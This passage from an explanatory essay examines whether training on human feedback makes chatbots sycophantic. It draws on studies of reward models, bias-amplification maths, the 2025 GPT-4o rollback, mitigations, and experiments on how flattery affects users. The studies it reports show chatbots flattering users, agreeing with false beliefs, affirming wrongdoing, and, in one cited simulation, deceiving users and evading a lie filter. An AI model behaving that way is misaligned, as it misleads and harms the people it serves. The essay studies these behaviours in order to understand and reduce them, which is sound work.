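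There is some indirect evidence against the idea that feeds make their users more predictable. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a trial of a recommender whose settings users could adjust. The click rate on personalised recommendations stayed between 65 and 67 per cent for 53 days. It should have risen if the system had been making people easier to please, though 53 days may be too short to show this and the trial wasn't designed to test it.

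Personalisation doesn't always narrow people's tastes either. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that Netflix's recommender leads to more varied viewing than recommending whatever is popular would. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study in which two personalised systems led individual customers to buy a wider range of products but concentrated overall sales on fewer products. But variety is a poor measure of predictability, since someone who watches a thriller every Friday and a cartoon every Saturday has varied tastes and is still easy to predict.

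The experiments in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) come closest to tracing a change in users to what a system rewards. People chose from rankings that updated in response to their choices. When the rankings were personalised and rewarded engagement, audiences became more polarised and consumed more extreme content than under a neutral ranking. The experiments changed both features together, so they can't separate their effects. People can also consume more extreme content because a ranking matches their existing tastes, without those tastes changing.

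### An experiment that would test Russell's claim

A direct test would need feeds that differ only in what they are trained to maximize. Volunteers could use the same video app, with the same catalogue, for six months. One group would get a feed trained to win the next click, a second would get a feed trained to win clicks over many weeks, and a third would get a random selection. Much of the software already exists in *WatchLens* (2026), a research platform that lets experimenters choose the recommendation policy. Its first case study used 1,000 short videos to compare similar recommendations with varied ones.

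Every week, all three groups would also see a few test videos chosen at random. Because the feeds don't choose these videos, their growing knowledge of each user can't affect the responses. For each group, the researchers would train a new model on the same number of test responses and measure how well it predicted the rest. They would also estimate the highest click rate that any feed could get from a user u with the catalogue C:

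$$V(u) = \max_{i \in C} P(u \text{ clicks on } i)$$

Both measures matter, because a user who never clicks is predictable too. The researchers would also have to keep paying people to respond to the test videos after they stopped using the app. Otherwise a feed could appear to make its users more predictable by driving the unpredictable ones away, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulation.

If Russell is right, predictability and V should both rise most in the group whose feed looks furthest ahead, and that feed should get fewer clicks early on than it could have. An equal rise under both trained feeds would suggest that the change is a side effect of showing people what they already like. If neither measure rose more than in the random group, the trained feeds would only have learned about their users, not changed them.

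Training a feed to change people raises an ethical problem, which is partly why Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it. An experiment could test the mechanism without pushing anyone towards political extremes by limiting the feed to subjects such as cookery and football.

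## Whether human feedback makes chatbots flatter

Companies keep the data behind their feeds private, so researchers have to infer what a feed's reward encourages. With chatbots, they can examine the reward directly, because several developers have published the comparisons they use to train reward models, and some have published the reward models too. Researchers can count how often people chose the answer that agreed with a mistaken user, and calculate how training on those choices would affect a chatbot.

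### The first measurements

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that training on human judgements could favour answers that appeal to the judges but are flawed. A year later, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues gave a multiple-choice opinion test, like the one Yang and colleagues later used, to models trained with RLHF only to be helpful. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view. RLHF had not increased this tendency, but Perez and colleagues still suspected that flaws in human preferences caused it.

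Sharma and colleagues moved from multiple-choice questions to ordinary writing tasks and tested five chatbots in use in 2023: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five praised, agreed and backed down in the ways described at the start. They had also all been trained on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in that training.

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model of the workers' choices:

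$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal. The weight α_i measures how much the feature matters when the other 22 stay the same. This simple model predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices left out of its training data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

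Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer workers would choose, though it was not always the best predictor. Truthfulness also helped. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so the workers only mildly preferred agreement and truth.

The researchers next tested what happens when truth and agreement with the user conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each message had three possible replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored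 the agreeing reply higher 45 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent figure is less damning than it looks. The agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 attempts, picked with another reward model, and they were compared with short corrections that gave no reasons, so the reward model may have been rewarding detail. The 45 per cent figure comes from a fairer comparison.

People did better than that, but not reliably. Five crowd-workers without internet access compared each pair of replies, one agreeing with a user's misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but less consistently as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user in the conversation, so they had no mistake of their own to defend. Some were persuaded by a good argument for a false claim, much like the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

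Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. The researchers used *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N rose from 1 to 32, the chosen answers followed users' wrong guesses less often and repeated their misattributions of poems less often. During Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, however, both repeated misattributions and feedback slanted towards what the user liked became more common.

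The same reward model, then, reduced one kind of sycophancy in one test and increased it in another.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues derived a condition that could explain such results. Their β is the inverse of the one in Lambert's formula, so a larger β means stronger optimisation for reward. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(βr) and divides it by Z, where r is the answer's reward and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers.

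Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. After training, the average of A is E[A e^(βr)]/Z, where E is an average over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the original average, E[A], gives

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

Z is always positive, so training increases agreement exactly when A and e^(βr) have positive covariance, that is, when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(βr).

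Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 40 per cent of its answers, and the reward model gives 1 to agreement and 0 to correction. With β = 1, the new share of agreement is

$$\frac{0.4\,e}{0.4\,e + 0.6} \approx 0.64$$

If the model starts at 2 per cent agreement, the same reward raises it to only about 5 per cent. With only these two scores, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting share of agreement. This product is tiny when the model nearly always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the reward barely increases agreement in a model that is confident in its own knowledge.

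That protection fails under harder optimisation. With β = 5, the model that started by agreeing 2 per cent of the time reaches 75 per cent, and the one that started at 40 per cent reaches 99 per cent. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β in this example, so a large enough β brings any starting rate above zero close to 100 per cent.

Average rewards can also be misleading. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95 per cent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5 per cent are so charming that they score 5. Agreeing answers then average only 0.25, compared with 1 for corrections. If a model starts out agreeing 40 per cent of the time, gentle training with β = 0.5 lowers that to 39 per cent, but training with β = 1 raises it to 67 per cent, because the exponential gives the few charming answers much more weight. A developer who tried only gentle training would wrongly conclude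 that stronger training also reduces agreement.

Best-of-N works in much the same way. If agreeing answers always score higher than corrections, the chosen answer agrees whenever at least one of the N attempts does. With four attempts, the 40 per cent agreement rate rises to 87 per cent, and the 2 per cent rate rises to about 8 per cent.

In these formulas, the starting model matters as much as the reward. Sharma and colleagues drew their best-of-N answers from a version of Claude 1.3 but studied reinforcement learning on a different model with different prompts. That may be why the same reward model led to answers that repeated users' mistakes less often in one case and more often in the other.

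### From raters to rewards

Optimisation can amplify a bias towards agreement only if the reward already contains one. Shapira and colleagues trace this bias to *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparing two corrections can show which is better, but it can't by itself rank agreement above correction.

For each mixed pair, the researchers take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, and then average over all such pairs:

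$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correction preferred})}\right]$$

If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward exactly when B is positive. When the fit is imperfect, this still holds if B is large compared with the error.

B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1 per cent of the time against the tenth, which is superb. Agreement wins 54 per cent of all comparisons, yet B is about −0.09, so gentle training on these ratings would make the model correct people slightly more often. A few excellent corrections in the data can therefore offset many mediocre ones, if raters recognise the excellent ones.

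Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would favour agreement with something false. A supportive answer may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong, or the rater may share the misconception and choose the answer that matches it. The second problem should be worst when users rate replies to their own messages, so the researchers conjecture, but did not test, that training on users' own ratings produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' judgments. If they are right, the thumbs-up is a riskier signal than the paid comparison, because it always comes from the person who asked.

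They did test how often reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took a set of factual questions and added to each either a user's wrong suggestion or a user's objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

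As predicted, when N grew, best-of-N sampling chose more sycophantic answers on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and less sycophantic ones on the others. Across all the prompts, a model trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than the model it started from, even though corrections had the higher average score on most prompts. This may be because a model that already corrects nearly everyone on the easy prompts has little room to improve there but plenty of room to get worse on the hard ones.

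### What raters chose in three datasets

The main challenge to the idea that raters teach chatbots to flatter comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) objected that most studies count agreement whether or not the user was right. They built an automated grader that classifies a user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, then rates the reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (an explicit endorsement). Agreement counts against a reply only if the claim needed correcting. The grader matched the majority verdict of human judges on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

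The researchers applied it to three sets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF is the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website. For Community Alignment, which was designed to capture people's differing values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers at a time.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
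|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, but agreeableness often didn't differ at all. The gap also depended heavily on the kind of claim:

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
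|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

Many of the positive gaps are harmless, because raters who prefer agreement with a true claim are rewarding accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple view that raters generally like agreement.

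Invalid moral claims, such as a user's insistence that it was fine to read a partner's messages, are the more telling cases. On these claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred answers that leaned toward the user's view, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back. The effect of the stakes varied by dataset. As they rose from low to high, the overall gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

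The contrast on invalid moral claims fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate replies to their own messages, since Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users of the site. But the three projects also differed in their instructions, participants, subjects and the models that wrote the answers, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt.

### What optimisation does with a small bias

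Shapira and colleagues explain how raters' bias makes chatbots sycophantic, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that the bias is small and patchy. The two papers seem to disagree, but a small bias in the ratings doesn't necessarily have a small effect after training.

Take only the pairs in which one answer was more agreeable than the other. In HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable one 59 per cent of the time, and in Community Alignment 52 per cent. Suppose a model agrees with 20 per cent of false claims, these preferences apply to false claims, and nothing else affects the reward. The optimal policies would then agree this often:

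| Ratings | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 26% | 90% |
| Community Alignment | 22% | 40% |

These figures show how strong the amplification can be. They don't predict what a real chatbot would do, because accuracy, clarity and length also affect rewards, and developers stop training long before the policy reaches its theoretical optimum. The table also applies overall preferences to false claims, although the Meta study found that preferences differ between true and false ones. The same mathematics would amplify pushback where the Community Alignment annotators preferred it.

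The papers are compatible on the main point. Shapira and colleagues found a tilt towards agreement on a minority of prompts, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for agreement is concentrated in certain kinds of conversation. Together, the findings suggest that training on human comparisons makes chatbots more sycophantic on some subjects and less so on others.

Human feedback can make chatbots flatter even when the raters' preferences are harmless. Suppose 80 per cent of the claims in a dataset are true, and raters choose the agreeing answer 70 per cent of the time for true claims but only 40 per cent of the time for false ones. If the reward model can't tell which claims are true, it learns only that the agreeing answer wins 64 per cent of comparisons, and it scores that answer 0.58 points higher for every claim. Training a chatbot against this reward model would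 then increase agreement with false claims, even though the raters usually preferred disagreement in those cases.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility briefly. Shapira and colleagues' theorems about raters exclude it because they assume the reward model can fit each prompt separately. It may be the most worrying cause of sycophancy, since better-behaved raters wouldn't prevent it. Developers would instead need reward models with more knowledge, or more examples of mistaken users in the data.

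The obvious test is to train a separate copy of one model on each of the three datasets and compare how often the copies agree with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the ratings but did not train a model on them.

Evidence from finished models is mixed, as Yang and colleagues found when they compared training stages. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* covers far more models, with 741 training snapshots from 30 lineages. Its main test uses short moral accounts, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after this disagreement than after a neutral remark. This difference typically changed by about 11 percentage points between the base model and the finished one, rising in some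 lineages and falling in others.

Averages hide part of what training did. The researchers also recorded which accounts made each model give way, and tested how well an earlier snapshot predicted the finished model's pattern. For the Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B, the snapshot taken after imitation removed 53 per cent of the prediction error left after allowing for the model's behaviour without pressure. The snapshot taken after preference training removed 92 per cent. For the Think version, which learns to reason at length before answering, the figures were 89 and 91 per cent, so imitation had already produced nearly all of the pattern. Preference training can therefore change where a model gives way, even if the average stays the same. This doesn't establish that the changes are for the worse, because the test treats abandoning a wrong verdict the same as abandoning a right one.

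### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming more sycophantic after a change in training is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

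The new reward for thumbs-ups was one of several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It said the combined changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A weighted sum shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an agreeing answer one point below a correction, and the thumbs-up signal scores it two points above. If thumbs-ups carry 20 per cent of the weight, the agreeing answer trails by 0.4 points overall. If they carry 40 per cent, it leads by 0.2. Once their weight passes one third, optimisation pushes the model towards agreement, even though neither signal has changed and each may look reasonable when tested alone.

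OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. Automated tests of skills and behaviour gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company's research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, were not yet part of the approval process. Safety tests focused on malicious users and on serious risks such as cyberattacks. Experts who talked to the model felt that it was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

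The fourth check was a trial with a small number of users, who liked the new version. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. The company was therefore judging the update partly by the same reaction it had just trained the model to produce. A model would do well in this trial whether it had become more useful or had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattering people.

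OpenAI released the update because of these results and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to delay a release over personality problems even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions.

The episode is good evidence that users' ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither of its posts gives measurements of the model with and without the thumbs-up signal. Its account is also a reason not to blame human feedback in general, because OpenAI says another reward had been restraining sycophancy, though it didn't say how much of that reward came from human raters.

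### Automated judges and user profiles

OpenAI's first post on the episode also promised "more personalization features" to let users choose how ChatGPT behaves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a different kind of personalisation, giving the chatbot a description of the user, and found that this increased sycophancy more than anything else they measured in deployed models.

Researchers built a set of 3,298 messages designed to tempt a chatbot into unwarranted agreement, each written for one of 953 fictional people. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person. A matching profile placed directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini).

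Someone else's profile made little difference, so a longer prompt alone wasn't the cause. A long conversation about science and mathematics, with no profile, lowered the rate by 1.45 points. Long personal conversations raised it by about 2 points, even when they had been with a different person. The rate rose by only 2.42 points when the science conversation came between the profile and the message. OpenAI said that memory had worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

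Nobody trained the models between these tests, so the profiles increased agreement without any new human feedback. A model's earlier training may still affect how strongly it reacts to a profile. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, for example, chatbots learned from ratings to treat gullible users differently, based on little more than a short description of each user.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions still rewarded sycophancy. Those for "social harmony" told the judge to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

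The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 20 such sets of instructions, and with 20 others that rewarded the reverse of each quality. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately on 39.88 per cent of the test messages and the second on 36.93 per cent, a difference of 2.95 points. With a neutral judge, the figure was 37.89 per cent. The difference had been 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped.

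This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how common it is, because the researchers searched thousands of qualities for ones likely to favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 at random, the effects went in both directions. The effect is also small compared with the roughly 37 per cent that remained even when judges rewarded the opposite qualities, at least on these deliberately difficult messages.

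### Penalising agreement

If the reward gives too much credit for agreement, a developer could subtract some. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that prevents training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. On prompts where the user is wrong, the corrected reward is r − λA. The deduction is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

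where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the first example, where agreement scored 1 and correction 0, λ is 1 and the two become equal. In the example with a few very charming answers, with β = 1, it is about 1.12. The researchers prove that the resulting policy stays as close as possible to the one that ordinary RLHF would have produced, so the developer gives up as little as possible of what the rest of the reward taught.

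The penalty stops agreement from rising but doesn't lower it, so a model that began by agreeing with 40 per cent of false beliefs still agrees with 40 per cent. A larger penalty would reduce this, but would also move the model further from the ordinary RLHF policy.

Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and choosing among several answers. The penalty needs software that can recognise agreement, even when a chatbot agrees by leaving out an objection. A model trained against imperfect software may learn to agree in ways the software doesn't detect, much as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' booking simulation began to discourage people from travelling once a filter had caught their lies.

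The developer must also know that the user is wrong, because the formula applies only to false beliefs. Software can check the answer to a maths problem, but not who is right in a quarrel between sisters. A general penalty on agreement would penalise a chatbot for siding with someone who is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly warns that training a model to resist users can make it worse at revising its answers when it should.

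Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried a reward that uses neither human ratings nor correct answers. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times while the user insists on one side. With each answer, it also predicts how often the group will answer "true". An answer then earns

$$\log \frac{\text{share of the group that gave this answer}}{\text{share the group predicted}}$$

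plus a second score for the accuracy of the prediction. Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true, and the model's answers predict that 45 per cent of the group will say "false". If 60 per cent do, each "false" answer earns log(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29. Each "true" answer earns log(0.40/0.55), or about −0.32. This method comes from economics, where researchers use it to encourage honest answers to surveys when nobody can check them.

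After this training, the model changed 4 per cent of its answers under pressure, down from 23 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. The method worked about as well as training on the correct answers, but took much more computing than other ways of reducing sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues show that changing the reward can remove a good deal of sycophancy, wherever it came from. But the reward elicits the model's existing beliefs, so it cannot reveal an error when the model shares the user's misconception. The main experiment also used only true-or-false questions, so it did not test praise for bad poems or advice about relationships.

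### How sycophantic current models are

According to TechInsider, a Russian news site, researchers at Stanford University checked whether known weaknesses of language models still existed. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models had almost stopped inventing references. But three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

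Without profiles, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with between 0.18 and 47.88 per cent of the messages, depending on the model. They came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Claude models had the lowest rates, close to zero. All these companies tune their models heavily after the first stage of training, so a commercial chatbot does not have to be highly sycophantic. The test messages were designed to provoke agreement, so the rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. The leading companies have also released newer models since the test.

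The models also agreed inappropriately more often when the user's message suggested that they didn't want to hear disagreement. They did so 34.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 14.0 per cent when the message suggested that the user was open to it.

Sycophancy rankings depend on the test. One benchmark, which measures how easily a model gives up a correct answer when a user argues with it, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models it covers. Another, ELEPHANT, tests open-ended personal advice and ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. A low sycophancy score on one test is therefore little reason to trust a model on the other.

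## Whether flattering chatbots change the people who use them

Russell's warning is about how a system changes its users, which benchmarks of chatbot behaviour don't measure. The feed he describes changes people in ways that later lead them to click more, so the equivalent question is whether flattery makes people more likely to reward the chatbot later. If flattery leads a user to stop apologising to his sister, he may be worse off, but this fits Russell's warning only if he also comes back more often or gives more thumbs-ups.

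A liking for flattery isn't enough either, because people may have had it all along. Suppose one group spends a month with a flattering chatbot (F) and another with a neutral one (N). Everyone then rates the same two new answers, one that flatters and one that corrects. Flattery has created an appetite for more flattery if this quantity is positive:

$$\big[r_F(\text{flattering}) - r_F(\text{correcting})\big] - \big[r_N(\text{flattering}) - r_N(\text{correcting})\big]$$

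If both groups rate the flattering answer 7 and the correction 5, the result is 0, even though everyone prefers flattery. If the first group's ratings are 8 and 4 instead, the result is 2, because its preference for flattery is 2 points stronger than the second group's. The available experiments measure related things, such as trust, attachment and the intention to return.

### One conversation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI models approve of what their users do. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The prompts were 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a quarrel. Other Reddit users had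 judged the poster to be at fault in all 2,000 cases.

A language model then judged whether each reply explicitly approved of the user's action. The researchers counted only replies that took a side and calculated the share that approved. The median model took a side in 885 replies to the advice requests and 1,432 replies to the harmful statements, so these rates leave out most of the replies.

The article's main figure, that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On the advice requests, humans approved 39 per cent of the time and the models about 87 per cent, a difference of 48 points. A relative increase of 48 per cent would have brought the models only to 58 per cent. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user in 51 per cent of cases. The human rate was zero because of how the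 researchers chose the posts, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The rate for harmful statements was 47 per cent, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

The models approved of advice-seekers' actions more than twice as often as the humans did. The human answers came from advice columnists and top-voted Reddit replies, according to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). They may be more critical than what a friend would say.

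The researchers next ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale.

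| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

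Among people discussing their own conflicts, flattery increased conviction by 25 per cent, reduced willingness to make amends by 10 per cent and increased intention to return by 13 per cent. In messages to the other person, half of the participants who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

A warm or machine-like tone made no difference to how participants judged the quarrel. They trusted the reply more when it was labelled as human, but it changed their judgement just as much when it was labelled as AI. Many described the flattering model as objective or fair.

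All participants were English speakers in the United States, and the researchers measured their intentions immediately after a single exchange. The researchers deliberately limited the live conversations to fairly minor, ambiguous conflicts. The experiments had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap in conviction may therefore come from criticism lowering people's conviction rather than flattery raising it.

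The effects on trust and the intention to return bear on Russell's argument, but the effect on apologies doesn't. The intention to return is weaker evidence than it looks, because each participant had dealt with only one version of the adviser and could prefer a more pleasing one without any change in taste. Higher trust is closer to what Russell described, since a person who trusts the chatbot more may rate its next bad answer more generously. Stronger conviction could similarly make a later correction more annoying. Cheng and colleagues didn't test either possibility. They warn of a feedback loop in which developers keep training for flattery because users like it, but that loop would work even if users never changed.

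### Three weeks of affirmation

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

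People normally preferred to take such problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the group with the flattering chatbot than in the group with the neutral one. The effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations, and it appeared early and persisted. People in the flattering group were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70.

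People who talked to the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as the neutral group did. They also felt about as well understood by other people and showed as much intellectual humility. They didn't become more certain of their views, and their emotional well-being was no different.

The weaker preference for friends has the same problem as the intention to return: each group was judging a different chatbot. The drop in social satisfaction is more informative because it concerns life outside the experiment. If friends start to seem less rewarding, a chatbot can compete with them more easily. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the drop accompanied a narrower gap between how well people felt understood by humans and by the chatbot, 0.13 points in the flattering group and 0.56 in the neutral one. But this outcome was exploratory, and people hadn't started to see their friends less.

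The best sign that reward grew is that participants felt better understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and that this feeling rose faster in the flattering group. The researchers erased the chatbot's memory after every conversation, so the ratings can't have risen because it had stored more information about people. Something about the participants must have changed, even if it was only how they used the chatbot. No other rating taken after the conversations increased, including how helpful people found them, so a company that trained on helpfulness ratings would have seen no growth in reward.

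In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. Their main reasons were that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to cite the most useful advice as a reason. The preference for flattery appeared after nine turns of conversation in total, so people probably already had it before the experiment.

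Many users find flattery irritating. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tested the chatbot with deliberately bad business ideas, and others wrote standing instructions telling it to stop praising them. But people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought affirmation. By a rough keyword count, about 1.4 per cent of the discussion concerned addiction. Posts on one forum can't show how common these reactions are, but they suggest that repeated flattery can make some people less inclined to reward it.

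Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme political views. Russell feared that feeds would cause this kind of change. For his full argument to apply to chatbots, people with more extreme views would also have to then give the chatbot more approval.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

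A British trial comes closer to Russell's criterion, although it studied friendliness rather than flattery. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the chatbot more or less "relationship-seeking" by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. The warmest versions joked, described feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant.

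In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. People tired of the warm versions at 0.17 points per conversation and warmed to the cold ones at 0.19, so the lead after k further conversations was roughly

$$11 - 0.36\,k$$

If this trend continued, the warm versions' lead would disappear after about 31 conversations, and the cold versions would have the higher total after about 62, or twelve weeks at one conversation each weekday. The decline could easily level off before then. Still, as with clickbait, a developer who trains on first reactions, here ratings of first conversations, will overestimate how much people go on enjoying a warm chatbot.

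But participants became more attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less. Each week they reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. People using the warm versions scored 6 points higher on average, and their scores rose faster, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. By the end, they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a companion study where people had only one conversation, warmth had no such effect a month later.

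This is the strongest evidence that using a chatbot can make people want more of what it offers. The question about future companionship was about AI in general, so the answers weren't just reviews of the assigned chatbot. Training a chatbot on ratings after each conversation would penalise the behaviour that causes this change, because the ratings fell, while training on return visits could reinforce it.

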